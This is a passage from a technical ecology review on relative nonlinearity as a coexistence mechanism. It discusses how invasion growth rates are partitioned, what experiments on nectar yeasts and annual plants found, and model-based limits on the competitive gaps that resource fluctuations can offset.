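Johnson and Hastings also object to the purpose of scaling factors. When species specialize on different resources, average resource levels explain much of why they coexist, and scaling factors are designed to cancel that part of the explanation.

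Their main example has three consumers and two resources. Consumer 1 lives almost entirely on resource 1, and consumers 2 and 3 almost entirely on resource 2. Consumers 2 and 3 are a gleaner and an opportunist of the kind Armstrong and McGehee described. Consumer 1 should persist because it has its own food, and consumer 3 because of relative nonlinearity.

| Exact parts of consumer 1's invasion growth rate | With scaling factors | With equal weights |
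|---|---|---|
| Fluctuation-independent causes | −7.50 | +0.96 |
| Relative nonlinearity | +8.52 | +0.05 |
| Invasion growth rate | 1.01 | 1.01 |

With scaling factors, consumer 1 seems to survive because of relative nonlinearity, even though it responds linearly to both resources and barely uses the one that fluctuates. This happens because the factors are large, about 84 and 64 with opposite signs. Consumers 2 and 3 respond only a twentieth as strongly to resource 1 as consumer 1 does, so the two factors have to differ in size by about 20 to cancel that resource's effect. The large factors also multiply the effect of fluctuations on the gleaner, and the calculation includes the result in consumer 1's relative nonlinearity.

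### Alternatives to scaling factors

The simplest alternative is to weight all residents equally, as Ellner and colleagues did in 2018. In the three-consumer example, this method attributes consumer 1's persistence to its food and consumer 3's to relative nonlinearity, as expected.

Equal weights can fail when one species' population responds much faster than the others. Johnson and Hastings made consumer 1's population respond 100 times as fast, which hardly changed consumer 3's growth rate of about 0.055. Yet the calculation with equal weights gave consumer 3 a gain of 0.138 from specializing on resource 1, which it barely eats. That gain came from a small discrepancy in consumer 1's growth, magnified by consumer 1's faster response.

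One proposal is to divide out this difference with speed conversion factors, which are usually ratios of generation times. In the example, these reduced the false gain from 0.138 to 0.001. In the lottery model they equal the scaling factors, because both are ratios of adult death rates.

A third approach compares a species' growth when rare with its own growth when common, instead of with the resident's growth. Using it on the same consumers, Johnson and Hastings attributed the gleaner's growth almost entirely to relative nonlinearity and the opportunist's to average resource levels. The gleaner grows better when rare partly because it is no longer causing the cycles that harm it. The method correctly describes what changes when a species becomes rare, but it doesn't identify which species specializes on variation. It also can't explain why a species fails to invade, because such a species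 may never become common enough for the comparison.

### Which weighting to use

For two species competing for one resource, the ratio of slopes is the best weighting, for the same reason that curvature has to be compared relative to slope. The other weightings can hide relative nonlinearity even in this simple case.

This is clear from Church and colleagues' pair when the prey alternate between 30 and 56.7. Species 2's generation time is 2 and species 1's is 1.25, so the speed conversion factor is 0.625. The table gives the parts of species 2's invasion growth rate in thousandths, rounded:

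| Part | Ratio of slopes (1.56) | Equal weights (1) | Generation times (0.625) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady prey at 40 | −6.2 | −6.2 | −6.2 |
| Rise in mean from 40 to 43.3 | +0.5 | +7.5 | +12.2 |
| Variation around the mean | +7.1 | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| Invasion growth rate | +1.4 | +1.4 | +1.4 |

The mean is higher only because the prey fluctuate, so the effect of fluctuations includes both the higher mean and the variation around it. These two parts add up to about 7.5 whichever weight is used, because the resident's gain from the higher mean exactly cancels its loss from the variation, and multiplying both by the same weight still gives a sum of zero. Taken alone, the variation seems to have no effect with equal weights and to harm species 2 with generation times. Researchers who use either weighting should therefore report the total too.

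For communities with several resources, Johnson and Hastings's case against scaling factors is convincing, particularly when the factors are large. They recommend equal weights for species with similar generation times and speed conversion factors for species with very different generation times. If generation times are similar but the two methods lead to different conclusions, they advise reporting the disagreement.

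Scaling factors remain useful in theoretical work on what can't explain coexistence, such as Chesson and Huntly's argument about disturbance. There, they help show that average resource levels cannot support every species, even though the same calculation may be a poor guide to why a particular species persists.

### Checks for a misattribution

One way to check a partition is to add up its parts and compare the total with an invasion growth rate calculated directly. In the three-consumer example, the small-fluctuation version of the scaling-factor method gave consumer 1 a total of 2.9, almost three times its true rate. The exact version gave the correct total but still pointed to the wrong mechanism, so a correct total doesn't guarantee a correct partition.

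Large parts with opposite signs are another reason for caution. A growth rate of 1 made up of +8.5 and −7.5 depends heavily on the weights, so the researcher should repeat the calculation with other weights and slightly different parameter values. A part that changes sign is weak evidence for any mechanism.

The most direct check is to simulate the community without fluctuations and let the resident settle at its steady state. If the invader still grows about as fast, it doesn't depend on relative nonlinearity. Consumer 1 does, since resource 2 contributes so little to its growth. Species 2 in Church and colleagues' pair declines without fluctuations, so it depends on them.

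Coexistence that depends on fluctuations is not necessarily due to relative nonlinearity, because the storage effect needs fluctuations too. In 2016, Ellner and colleagues studied two diatoms that coexisted only when temperature varied. The storage effect was too small to explain their coexistence, so the researchers inferred that relative nonlinearity must be essential. They withdrew that conclusion in a 2018 paper because they had overlooked the species' nonlinear responses to temperature itself. Relative nonlinearity of competition has to be calculated from the species' responses to the resource, since whatever remains after subtracting the storage effect may have other causes.

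The labels also depend on how researchers define "environment" and "competition". Barabás and colleagues point out that treating a species' whole growth rate as competition makes the usual storage-effect term zero in any model. The link between conditions and competition still affects growth, but it is counted in a different term. Two studies can therefore assign different shares to relative nonlinearity without disagreeing about the biology, and they can be compared only if they use the same definitions and weights.

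## Measuring its strength in experiments and field communities

Researchers have calculated how much relative nonlinearity contributes to coexistence in only a few real systems: yeasts that live in flower nectar, and wild plants in California, Mexico and southern China. The yeast study is closest to the theory, because the competitors share a fluctuating resource and the researchers measured how each species' growth responds to it. The plant studies cover more species under more natural conditions, but in most, "relative nonlinearity" refers to a somewhat different quantity.

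### Nectar yeasts

Nectar yeasts travel from flower to flower on pollinators and multiply on each new flower's amino acids until these run out, so the resource arrives in pulses. Sugar affects the yeasts mainly through osmotic stress, and its concentration varies between flowers. *Species coexistence through simultaneous fluctuation-dependent mechanisms* (Letten, Dhami and colleagues, 2018) used this system to compare relative nonlinearity, which depends on the amino acid pulses, with the storage effect caused by variation in sugar concentration.

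They grew four species separately in artificial nectar with 10%, 30% or 50% sucrose and at least eight levels of amino acids, and fitted a saturating growth curve to each species at each sugar level. They then used the curves to simulate competition in all six pairs. In the simulations, a fifth of the cells moved to fresh nectar with a new supply of amino acids every 48 hours. The sugar stayed at one level in three treatments and alternated between 10% and 50% in a fourth. To test the predictions, they ran all 24 combinations of pair and treatment as real cultures for 24 days, or 12 transfers.

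The cultures matched the predictions in 83% of cases, but all except one of these correct predictions were that a species would disappear. The model predicted coexistence for two pairs, both under alternating sugar. In one of them, *Metschnikowia gruessii* eliminated *Starmerella bombicola* instead, possibly because the two also interact in ways unrelated to amino acids.

The other pair, *M. reukaufii* and *M. koreensis*, coexisted in three of four cultures. When Letten and colleagues repeated the treatment with eight new cultures, both species were present in all eight on day 16 but in only four on day 24. The late losses may reflect slow exclusion. If the ratio of one species to its rival falls by a fifth at each transfer, it is still about 7% of its starting value after 12 transfers, so a culture can contain both species on the last day even though one is being excluded.

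Letten and colleagues used the simulation method of Ellner and colleagues to find out why the model predicted coexistence for this pair. *M. reukaufii* has the lower average R* and would win if the amino acid supply were steady and the sugar stayed at its mean level. The growth curve of *M. koreensis* bends less sharply, so the pulses favor it. *M. koreensis* would exclude *M. reukaufii* if only relative nonlinearity operated, and the reverse would happen with only the storage effect, which helps *M. reukaufii* alone. Each can invade the other only when both mechanisms operate.

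The treatments with constant sugar show what relative nonlinearity could do alone, because the yeasts still received amino acids in pulses but constant sugar rules out a storage effect. Relative nonlinearity consistently narrowed the gap between competitors in this system, but the model did not predict coexistence in any of the 18 combinations of pair and constant sugar level. This fits Chesson's view that relative nonlinearity mainly modifies other mechanisms. However, Letten and colleagues used only one pulse size and one interval between pulses, and a different schedule might have given a different result.

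Every treatment had pulses, so the experiment couldn't show what would happen under a steady supply of amino acids. The share due to relative nonlinearity therefore comes entirely from the model, and it depends on how the resident's growth is weighted against the invader's. Letten and colleagues gave them equal weight. When they instead estimated the weights from the growth curves, the contribution of relative nonlinearity to *M. koreensis*'s growth when rare rose by 25%. *M. reukaufii* could then invade even without the storage effect, although that effect still supplied almost a quarter of its growth. The equal-weight figure leaves out the rise in the average amino acid level that pulses cause, which also helps *M. koreensis* catch up.

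### Two experiments in a California grassland

Ecologists have long distinguished "grass years" from "forb years" in California's grasslands (forbs are broad-leaved herbs). In *Rainfall variability maintains grass-forb species coexistence* (2019), Hallett, Shoemaker and colleagues tested whether variable rainfall lets a wild oat, *Avena barbata*, coexist with a forb, *Erodium botrys*. They sowed the two species in different proportions and at two densities. Using retractable roofs, they created a dry fall, a dry spring or a dry growing season in some plots and left others wet.

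For each rainfall pattern, they estimated how many seeds a plant produces without neighbors and how much each neighbor reduces that number (the competition coefficient, usually written α). They then ran a population model using 72 years of local rainfall records.

Both species had positive invasion growth rates over the record. Rainfall variation helped *Erodium* mainly by changing the competition coefficients, an effect that Hallett and colleagues call relative nonlinearity in alpha. The storage effect slightly harmed *Erodium*.

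In Hallett and colleagues' model, variable rainfall increased the growth of *Avena* and *Erodium* when each was rare, but the two species could coexist without it. This supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that variable rainfall was integral to coexistence. *Avena* could invade when any one of the four rainfall patterns was repeated every year, and *Erodium* could invade when every year was dry or had a dry fall, so the model predicts that they would coexist in a constantly dry climate. Both could also invade under average conditions.

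The estimates for *Erodium* are also very uncertain. In years with a dry fall but a normal spring, its estimated seed production without neighbors is 157 per plant, with a standard error of 835, and the coefficient for *Avena*'s effect on it is 0.22, with a standard error of 1.30. Only 12% of years are of this type, but they account for about 60% of *Erodium*'s average seed production and of *Avena*'s average effect on it. These averages are the baseline for measuring the effect of variation.

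In a rough calculation from the published estimates, variation in the coefficients adds about 0.56 to *Erodium*'s growth rate when *Avena*'s numbers are held constant. Growth rates in these plant studies are natural logarithms of the yearly change in numbers, so this multiplies *Erodium*'s numbers by an extra 1.75 each year. If the coefficient in dry-fall years were 0.01, its value in fully dry years, instead of 0.22, the gain would be only about 0.10. Hallett and colleagues checked their partition by leaving out one of the four replicates at a time, but this can't replace a precise estimate of the coefficient.

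Several members of the same team returned to the site in 2016 with more species. Muehleisen, White and colleagues (2025), in *Fitness differences override variation-dependent coexistence mechanisms in California grasslands*, compared three introduced grasses and two native forbs under wet and dry falls. They grew a few plants of each species among stands of each of the others and found no coexistence in any of the ten pairs.

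Averaged over all invasions, differences between the species under average conditions contributed −1.09 to the invader's growth rate, and rainfall variation contributed +0.09 in total. The first effect would reduce a rare species to about a third of its numbers each year, while the second would increase them by only about a tenth.

One grass, *Vulpia myuros*, had a large influence on the average for relative nonlinearity. The table gives contributions to the invader's growth rate, with standard errors:

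| Mechanism | All five species | *Vulpia* only | Other four species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative nonlinearity in competition | +0.14 ± 0.33 | +2.37 ± 0.06 | −0.42 ± 0.22 |
| Storage effect and related interactions | +0.09 ± 0.28 | −1.61 ± 0.46 | +0.51 ± 0.24 |

Muehleisen and colleagues describe relative nonlinearity as largely destabilizing because it lowered the average growth of four of the five species when they were rare. But the figure for those four includes *Vulpia* only as a resident, not as an invader, so where variation favors *Vulpia* over a rival, it includes the rival's loss but omits *Vulpia*'s gain. The average over all five species, which is indistinguishable from zero, is a better guide because stabilization depends on the combined effect on both species in a pair.

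The two California experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results. Hallett and colleagues' grass and forb both come from Eurasia and the Mediterranean, and may have evolved different ways of using variable rainfall. California's native forbs share no such history with the introduced grasses. Hallett and colleagues also worked in a drought year, while Muehleisen and colleagues worked in a wet one, so their dry treatment resembled an ordinary dry year rather than a severe drought. Muehleisen and colleagues' model also kept germination the same in wet and dry falls, which could hide part of rainfall's effect.

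### A Mexican grassland and a Chinese greenhouse

In *Fluctuation-independent niche differentiation and relative non-linearity are the main drivers of coexistence*, Zepeda and Martorell (2019) examined whether each of 19 species in a semiarid Mexican grassland could invade a community of the others, instead of testing species in pairs. They fitted population models to 13 years of field records from 4,000 squares, each 10 cm across. According to the models, 17 of the 19 species could coexist stably.

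Coexistence depended mainly on niche differences that don't require fluctuations. Each species limited its own growth much more than that of others. Relative nonlinearity was the second most important mechanism, and the storage effect was negligible or harmful.

When species were rare, relative nonlinearity raised the growth of about a third of them, lowered that of another third and hardly affected the rest. It tended to help the species that benefited least from niche differences. But removing all year-to-year variation from the model had little effect on most species' ability to invade. Field records like these tend to give higher estimates of self-limitation than experiments do, so the study may overstate the importance of niche differences.

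A follow-up on the same 19 species, *Phylogenetic relatedness determines the strength of stable coexistence*, tested whether relative nonlinearity is stronger among close relatives. It could be if related species respond to the weather in similar ways, because their numbers would then rise and fall together and competition would fluctuate more. Close relatives were more synchronized, but coexistence was more stable between distant relatives because they competed less.

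Lin and Chu collected eight annual herbs from old fields in southern China and grew them in a greenhouse under four rainfall patterns based on 120 years of local records: wet throughout, dry throughout, dry before the flood season, and dry after it. They used the results to model each of the 28 pairs of species over many years. Seven pairs coexisted when rainfall followed its historical sequence, compared with two under constant average rainfall.

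To find the cause, Lin and Chu removed one kind of fluctuation at a time. When they held the strength of competition constant, four of five pairs no longer coexisted. These five were presumably the pairs that depended on variable rainfall to coexist. Holding each species' direct response to rainfall constant did not change the outcome for any pair.

*Interannual rainfall variability promotes species coexistence primarily through relative nonlinearity* (2026) also identifies fluctuating competition as the strongest of the mechanisms compared. Fluctuations in the species' direct responses promoted coexistence less strongly, and the interaction between the two tended to hinder it.

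The number of coexisting pairs is a coarse measure of these effects. A pair counts as coexisting even if one species' invasion growth rate is barely above zero, so a small error in a coefficient can change the count. The plants grew for only one season, and the model projected everything after that.

Some evidence suggests that interactions also vary with rainfall outside greenhouses. *Time-varying interactions drive species coexistence via rainfall variation* uses nine years of data on annual plants and wild bees to study how changing interactions affect the stability of whole communities. The two communities responded similarly to changes in rainfall. But the analysis doesn't isolate relative nonlinearity.

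### Interaction strength and resource variance

Lin and Chu call the effect of fluctuating competition coefficients "relative nonlinearity in interaction strength". Hallett and colleagues calculate much the same thing, as do Muehleisen and colleagues. This effect differs from the effect of resource variance, which depends on how much the resource fluctuates and how differently the species' growth curves bend. A competition coefficient measures neither of these, and it can change from year to year because neighbors take more water, grow taller or germinate earlier, or because the plant itself copes better with drought.

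Suppose, for example, that a plant of a rare species leaves 10/(1 + αN) offspring, where N is the number of neighbors and is always 100. If α is always 0.10, each plant leaves 0.91 offspring and the species declines. If α alternates between 0.01 and 0.19, which has the same average, each plant leaves 5 offspring in one year and 0.5 in the next, so the population grows 2.5-fold every two years. The fluctuation in α lets the species increase even though the number of neighbors never changes and the model includes no resource.

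The result also depends on the equation. Lin and Chu used the Ricker equation, in which each additional neighbor reduces seed production by a fixed percentage. The plant in the example would then leave 10e^(−αN) offspring. If α alternates between 0.01 and 0.03, the plant leaves 3.7 offspring in one year and 0.5 in the next, and its growth over the two years is exactly the same as with a constant α of 0.02. The benefit that Lin and Chu found must therefore be indirect. For example, varying coefficients may change the resident's numbers, or dormant seeds may reduce losses in bad years.

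A positive effect of varying coefficients also doesn't establish the feedback that relative nonlinearity requires, because rainfall determines the coefficients in these models and follows the same sequence whichever species is common.

The two quantities may still be related. If the coefficients vary because the species use soil water differently in wet and dry years, fluctuations in water could cause part of the effect. Testing this would require measuring soil water under each species separately. Hallett and colleagues monitored soil moisture, but each of their plots contained ten different sowings, including pure stands of both species. They describe their mechanisms as "analogous although not equivalent" to Chesson's, and expect that relative nonlinearity would also be important under his method.

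Zepeda and Martorell's calculation is closer to Chesson's theory. They kept the competition coefficients constant, so competition fluctuated only with the number of plants. But they didn't measure the resource the plants competed for, which was probably water.

The term "relative nonlinearity" can also refer to an effect unrelated to competition. For example, *A simulation-based approach to modern coexistence theory for empirical applications* reports a major contribution from "relative nonlinearity in response to temperature" for one of the two diatoms that coexisted only when temperature varied.

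### Why the verdicts differ

The main studies differ both in what they measured and in how they judged coexistence:

| Study | What fluctuates in the calculation | Competitors | Evidence for coexistence | Role of relative nonlinearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letten and colleagues | Amino acids, simulated | 6 pairs | Model and 24-day cultures | Equal to or larger than the storage effect |
| Hallett and colleagues | Competition coefficients | 1 pair | Model based on one season | Main benefit of variation for the forb |
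| Muehleisen and colleagues | Competition coefficients | 10 pairs | Model based on one season | Near zero on average |
| Zepeda and Martorell | Numbers of plants | 19 species together | Model based on 13 years | Second to niche differences |
| Lin and Chu | Competition coefficients | 28 pairs | Model based on one season | Largest effect of variation |

The choice of species explains part of the disagreement. Hallett and colleagues studied a pair that could already coexist under average conditions, so variation only had to strengthen an existing tendency. Most of the species Muehleisen and colleagues studied faced such large disadvantages that they could not have invaded even with a substantial benefit from variation. Studying more pairs also makes one unusual species less likely to determine the result, although *Vulpia* had a large effect even among ten pairs.

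Another reason is that the studies use different baselines. Letten and colleagues compare a fluctuating amino acid level with its average. The California studies compare real years with a hypothetical year of average seed production and average competition. A few extreme years can pull these averages far from what the plants usually experience, as the dry-fall estimates for *Erodium* do. The calculated effect of variation then depends heavily on those years.

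Results from pairs of species may not apply to whole communities. In Zepeda and Martorell's study, each rare species faced 18 others at once, and the fluctuations it experienced depended on all of them. A species that loses to a competitor in a pair might persist in a community where other species suppress that competitor, and a species that persists in a pair might be excluded from a community.

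Only the yeast study followed competitors for several generations under controlled conditions. The other studies predict whether competitors coexist, and their predictions can differ from what grows in the field. Muehleisen and colleagues' model predicts that native forbs cannot invade stands of introduced grasses, but a few forbs still grow at the site. They may be disappearing slowly, or something the model leaves out, such as grazing or disease, may be protecting them.

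### Is relative nonlinearity often weak?

Relative nonlinearity was at least as strong as the storage effect in several pairs of yeasts and contributed more in the Mexican grassland, so the evidence doesn't support the old assumption that it is generally weaker. But it was usually weak compared with lasting differences between species. Niche differences did more to maintain diversity in the Mexican grassland, and in Muehleisen and colleagues' experiment, the average disadvantage of a rare species was about eight times the average benefit from relative nonlinearity. Lin and Chu's result is the most favorable to relative nonlinearity, but even there variation added only five coexisting pairs out of a possible 28.

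Species in some communities may coexist without relative nonlinearity. *Coastal phytoplankton community dynamics, interactions, and coexistence*, in Oikos, reports that phytoplankton competed much more strongly within a genus than between genera. The researchers could explain coexistence without relative nonlinearity or the storage effect, and suspected that predators, viruses or other natural enemies were responsible. Relative nonlinearity could still have contributed, but the finding means that fluctuating nutrients and many coexisting species are not enough to show that it did.

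It is therefore reasonable to expect that relative nonlinearity is often weak, but the evidence is limited. Of the five main studies, only the one by Letten and colleagues calculates the effect of a fluctuating resource, and it covers four species. None of the five involves predators that make their prey cycle, the case where theory most clearly predicts the necessary feedback. The plant studies show that variable competition can matter, but they can't establish how strong the classic mechanism is.

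### A direct test

A direct test would change how the resource fluctuates and keep everything else the same. Nectar yeasts would suit this test because researchers already have their growth curves. Each culture would receive the same total amount of amino acids, either steadily or in pulses. Keeping sugar constant would rule out the storage effect.

Cells would have to die or leave at the same rate in both treatments. Letten and colleagues removed 80% of the cells whenever they added amino acids, so their pulses of food coincided with pulses of loss. Removing cells continuously at about 0.034 per hour would keep the average loss the same but make it steady.

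The researchers would first use the growth curves to look for a pulse size and interval at which both species should be able to invade. Letten and colleagues' schedule is unlikely to work, because their model predicted no coexistence at constant sugar. If no realistic schedule worked, that would be good evidence that relative nonlinearity is weak in these yeasts.

If a suitable schedule exists, the researchers would next grow each species alone and measure the amino acid level over several cycles. They would then add a few cells of the other species and measure its growth. Relative nonlinearity predicts that the gleaner will exclude the opportunist under a steady supply but that each will invade the other under pulses. The measured invasion growth rates should also match those calculated from the growth curves and the recorded amino acid levels.

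To test the feedback, the researchers could add and remove amino acids to reproduce each resident's recorded amino acid pattern in cultures without that resident. If the gleaner causes the larger fluctuations, a small population of either the gleaner or the opportunist should grow faster under the other species' pattern than under its own. Because the resident would be absent, toxins and other direct interactions could not explain the difference.

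The experiment should last well beyond 24 days, with enough replicates to distinguish slow exclusion from chance losses. It should also check for evolution, which Letten and colleagues suspected when *M. koreensis* nearly disappeared from one of their cultures with 50% sugar, then recovered and eliminated its rival. Freezing cells at the start and measuring their growth curves again alongside those of the survivors would show whether the species had changed during the experiment.

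## Calculating how large a competitive gap fluctuations can offset

Experiments have covered too few systems to show how strong relative nonlinearity can be. But researchers can use models to calculate a related limit, which is how much higher one species' R* can be than its rival's before fluctuations can no longer prevent its exclusion.

### Why ecologists thought the mechanism was weak

Abrams and Holt cited work by Hsu and by Chesson as examples of the consensus that cycles do little for coexistence. Hsu (1980), in *A competition model for a seasonally fluctuating nutrient*, modeled two species with saturating responses to a periodically added nutrient. Numerical studies of the model indicated that the two could coexist, so the doubt was mainly about how closely matched competitors had to be for fluctuations to let them coexist.

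Chesson (1994), in *Multispecies Competition in Variable Environments*, sorted mechanisms of coexistence into three categories: those that don't need fluctuations, the storage effect, and relative nonlinearity, which arises from differences in how nonlinearly species respond to fluctuating competition. Johnson and Hastings attribute the low standing of relative nonlinearity partly to Chesson's finding that, when species compete for a single resource, it can add only one species to the community, while the storage effect can add any number. This finding limits how many species can coexist, but it doesn't limit how unequal two coexisting species can be.

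Chesson's general theory can't settle how large a competitive gap fluctuations can offset, either. As Barabás and colleagues explain, it approximates growth rates by assuming that fluctuations are small, and small fluctuations have small effects. Predators can drive their prey from near carrying capacity almost to extinction, and cycles that large require calculating growth rates without this approximation.

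### How much consumer-driven cycles can offset

Abrams and Holt calculated this gap for Armstrong and McGehee's model, in which the gleaner's growth rate saturates as the resource increases and the opportunist's rises linearly. They measured the coexistence bandwidth, the range of the opportunist's R* over which the two species can coexist. They chose this measure because R* shifts with the weather and with death rates, so species that can coexist only within a narrow range are unlikely to stay in it.

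The opportunist's range runs from the gleaner's R* to the mean prey level over the gleaner's cycle. Abrams and Holt found this mean by simulation. The range's width depended mostly on how early the gleaner's response flattens, as these three cases show. Prey levels are fractions of the carrying capacity, K.

| Gleaner's half-saturation constant | Gleaner's R* | Highest R* at which the opportunist persists | Bandwidth | Diet overlap with the same bandwidth |
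|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.003 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 25% |

The first bandwidth is the narrowest listed for this model, and the second is the widest. The third is much narrower than the second, but the opportunist's R* can be almost eight times the gleaner's in the third case, compared with about three times in the second.

The last column addresses the criticism that the mechanism is weak. It shows the diet overlap that would give the same bandwidth in a standard model by the ecologist Robert MacArthur, in which two consumers coexist at steady densities because each prefers a different one of two foods. An overlap of 100% means identical diets, and 0% means that the consumers share no food. To match the third case, each consumer would have to eat its preferred food seven times as fast as the other food. To match the second,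 it would have to eat it about three times as fast, and to match the first, only about 10% faster. Ecologists readily accept a sevenfold difference in diet as an explanation for coexistence, so by this measure the mechanism is quite powerful when the gleaner is strongly saturating.

Equally wide bandwidths can cover different values, though. In the second case, MacArthur's equations give a range of about 0.07 to 0.50, while the cycles give 0.19 to 0.62. The cycles can therefore offset a larger disadvantage in R* (0.43 instead of 0.31), but only for the opportunist, whereas differences in diet can protect either consumer.

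These cycles are far too large for the small-fluctuation formula to be accurate. In the third case, even with the correct variance, the formula gives a rise in the mean prey level of 0.95 of the carrying capacity instead of 0.13.

### How far the result depends on the model

Abrams and Holt worried that their widest bandwidths came from unrealistic cycles. With a sharply saturating gleaner, the model's prey can fall many orders of magnitude below carrying capacity, and a real population that small might well die out. They added a small, constant immigration of prey to make the lows less extreme. When immigration was 1% of the prey's maximum growth, the bandwidths ranged from 0.07 to 0.33. At 10%, the largest was 0.24, and the most efficient gleaner they tried no longer caused cycles.

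Giving the gleaner a sigmoid response, which also protects scarce prey, had a similar effect. The bandwidth still reached 0.30 if the response curved upward only at very low prey levels, but it reached at most 0.13 if the upward curve extended to around the half-saturation point.

The shape of the opportunist's curve mattered more. Abrams and Holt took a gleaner with a half-saturation constant of 0.1 and an R* of 0.1, kept the 1% trickle, and made the opportunist saturate as well. The bandwidth was 0.26 with a linear opportunist, but fell to 0.11 when the opportunist's half-saturation constant equaled the carrying capacity, to 0.05 when it was half the carrying capacity, and to 0.03 when it was a third. Even in the last case the two consumers differed greatly, since the opportunist could eat 2.75 times as much as the gleaner when prey were at carrying capacity.

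This is the most serious limit on their reply, because every real consumer saturates eventually. Church and colleagues' two predators resemble the last case. When the carrying capacity is 120, their half-saturation constants are 0.08 and 0.34 times that value.

Other changes widened the range. For many values of the gleaner's R*, an opportunist whose intake rises with the square of prey density could coexist with the gleaner over 40–50% of the R* values at which the opportunist could live alone. When the opportunist's intake rose linearly with prey density but extra food raised its population growth at an accelerating rate, the bandwidth in the second case of the table rose from 0.43 to 0.55. Exactly how crowding slows the prey's growth made only a moderate difference.

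Competitors often differ somewhat in diet too, and the effects of cycles and diet differences don't simply add up. When diets overlapped by 50%, cycles widened the bandwidth only a little, partly because eating a second food steadied both prey populations and partly because the bandwidth was already wide. When diets overlapped by 80%, cycles contributed more than the diet difference did over almost the whole range in which cycles occurred. Cycles therefore help most when competitors eat nearly the same things.

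Abrams and Holt cite five studies, under natural or semi-natural conditions, of consumers whose half-saturation constant was at most a fifth of carrying capacity. But they acknowledge that few such measurements exist, so no one knows how common these consumers are. They also consider coexistence more restricted when the fluctuations come from outside the system, although Abrams later found conditions that make it less so.

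Together, the models suggest that relative nonlinearity is weak between two consumers with moderately different saturating curves, which may be the usual situation, but they don't support the view that it is inherently weak. Letten and colleagues later found that it rivaled the storage effect in nectar yeasts. Their finding is compatible with the models, because one mechanism can be as strong as another and still offset only a small gap.

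### When no fluctuation can help

A bandwidth from a simulation applies only to the model that produced it. For ruling the mechanism out, it is more useful to calculate a ceiling that applies to every pattern of fluctuation, using the two growth curves and the range of resource levels. The ceiling and the comparisons with it below are original calculations, not published results.

An invader can't persist if it grows more slowly than the resident at every resource level that occurs. More generally, it can't persist if its growth curve lies below at least one positive multiple of the resident's curve at all those levels. The resident's growth rate averages zero, so any multiple of it also averages zero, and the invader's average must be negative.

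For example, let the resident's growth rate be R/(R + 10) − 0.8 and the invader's R/(R + 41) − 0.66, with resource levels between 0 and 120. The curves cross at about 2.4 units, and below that level the invader declines more slowly than the resident, so the first rule doesn't exclude the invader. But multiplying the resident's curve by 0.807 puts it above the invader's at every level up to 120. The invader therefore dies out however the resource fluctuates within that range, which shows that crossing curves don't guarantee coexistence.

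Both rules assume that each species' growth depends only on the current resource level. They don't apply if the species store nutrients or if temperature changes their growth curves.

### The ceiling for two saturating species

The number 0.807 is the highest possible ratio of the invader's births to the resident's. At resource level R, this ratio is (R + 10)/(R + 41), which rises with R and reaches 130/161, or 0.807, at 120 units. The resident's births average 0.8 because they must balance its deaths, so the invader's can average at most 0.807 × 0.8 = 0.646. An invader with a death rate above 0.646 is certain to disappear.

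Fluctuations reach this ceiling exactly if the resource alternates between 0 and 120 and spends 86.7% of the time at 120. The resident then averages 0.867 × 120/130 = 0.8 births and breaks even, while the invader averages 0.867 × 120/161 = 0.646. The invader would have an R* of about 75 if its death rate were 0.646. The resident's R* is 40, so the most extreme fluctuations could offset an R* gap of about 35 units.

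The extreme pattern is best for the invader because its births rise faster and faster when plotted against the resident's births. Among all patterns that let the resident break even, the invader gains most from the one that stays at the two ends of the range. The ceiling is therefore lower if the resource never runs out completely or never reaches 120:

| Resource range while the resident is established | Highest death rate the invader could survive | Corresponding R* |
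|---|---|---|
| 20 to 100 | 0.538 | 48 |
| 5 to 120 | 0.612 | 65 |
| 0 to 120 | 0.646 | 75 |
| 0 to 500 | 0.754 | 126 |
| 0 upward, without limit | approaches 0.8 | approaches 164 |

Even a small increase in the resource's minimum, to 5 units, reduces the competitive gap that fluctuations can offset from 35 units to 25, because the resident's births rise steeply as the resource grows from low levels.

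The ceiling approaches 0.8 when the peaks have no limit because both species reach nearly their maximum birth rate at the peaks and have no births in between. Their average birth rates become almost equal, so an invader could survive nearly the same death rate as the resident.

For any two saturating species, the general formula for a resource that ranges from 0 to a maximum of R<sub>max</sub> is

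highest invader death rate = d₁ × (m₂/m₁) × (R<sub>max</sub> + a₁)/(R<sub>max</sub> + a₂),

where 1 denotes the resident, 2 the invader, d the death rate, m the maximum birth rate and a the half-saturation constant. The formula applies when a₂ is larger than a₁. If a₂ is smaller, fluctuations can only hurt the invader relative to the resident, and it does best if the resource stays at the resident's R*.

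### Why real cycles fall short

Real resources pass through intermediate levels rather than jumping between nothing and their maximum. As prey grow back, predators multiply and start to reduce prey numbers before the prey reach carrying capacity. The time spent at each level depends on how quickly both populations respond.

Abrams and Holt's simulations with the 1% trickle of immigrants allow a direct comparison. The table gives the bandwidth they found and the widest one possible if prey could follow any pattern between zero and carrying capacity:

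| Opportunist's half-saturation constant, as a fraction of K | Simulated bandwidth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None (linear response) | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

The simulated cycles reached more than half of the ceiling with a linear opportunist, but less than a quarter with the most similar pair of competitors. Saturation in the opportunist therefore lowers both the ceiling and the fraction of it that the cycles reach.

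When the carrying capacity is barely high enough for cycles, the offset falls much further short of its maximum. Church and colleagues' species 1 causes prey cycles only when the carrying capacity exceeds 90, so the cycles are still small at 93.05. They let species 2 break even with an R* of 41, one unit above species 1's. If the prey could alternate between 0 and 93, the offset would be about 25 units.

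A tighter limit exists for a linear opportunist whose prey grow logistically without immigration. It uses the formula given earlier for the variance of the prey while a saturating predator lives alone with them, (mean − R*) × (K − mean). The quantity R(R + a − K)²/(R + a) is never negative, so its average over the cycle isn't negative either. Expanding that average, then substituting the variance and the condition that births equal deaths on average, gives

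mean prey level < K × (gleaner's death rate / gleaner's maximum birth rate).

The opportunist's R* has to be below this value. In the three cases from Abrams and Holt's first table, the limits are 0.022, 0.65 and 0.16 of carrying capacity. The simulated limits were almost the same, at 0.022, 0.62 and 0.15. Allowing any pattern of resource fluctuation between zero and carrying capacity would have given 0.04, 0.72 and 0.18. In Armstrong and McGehee's example, the carrying capacity is 300 and the gleaner's death rate is two thirds of its maximum birth rate, so the opportunist's R* must be below 200. They set it at about 111.

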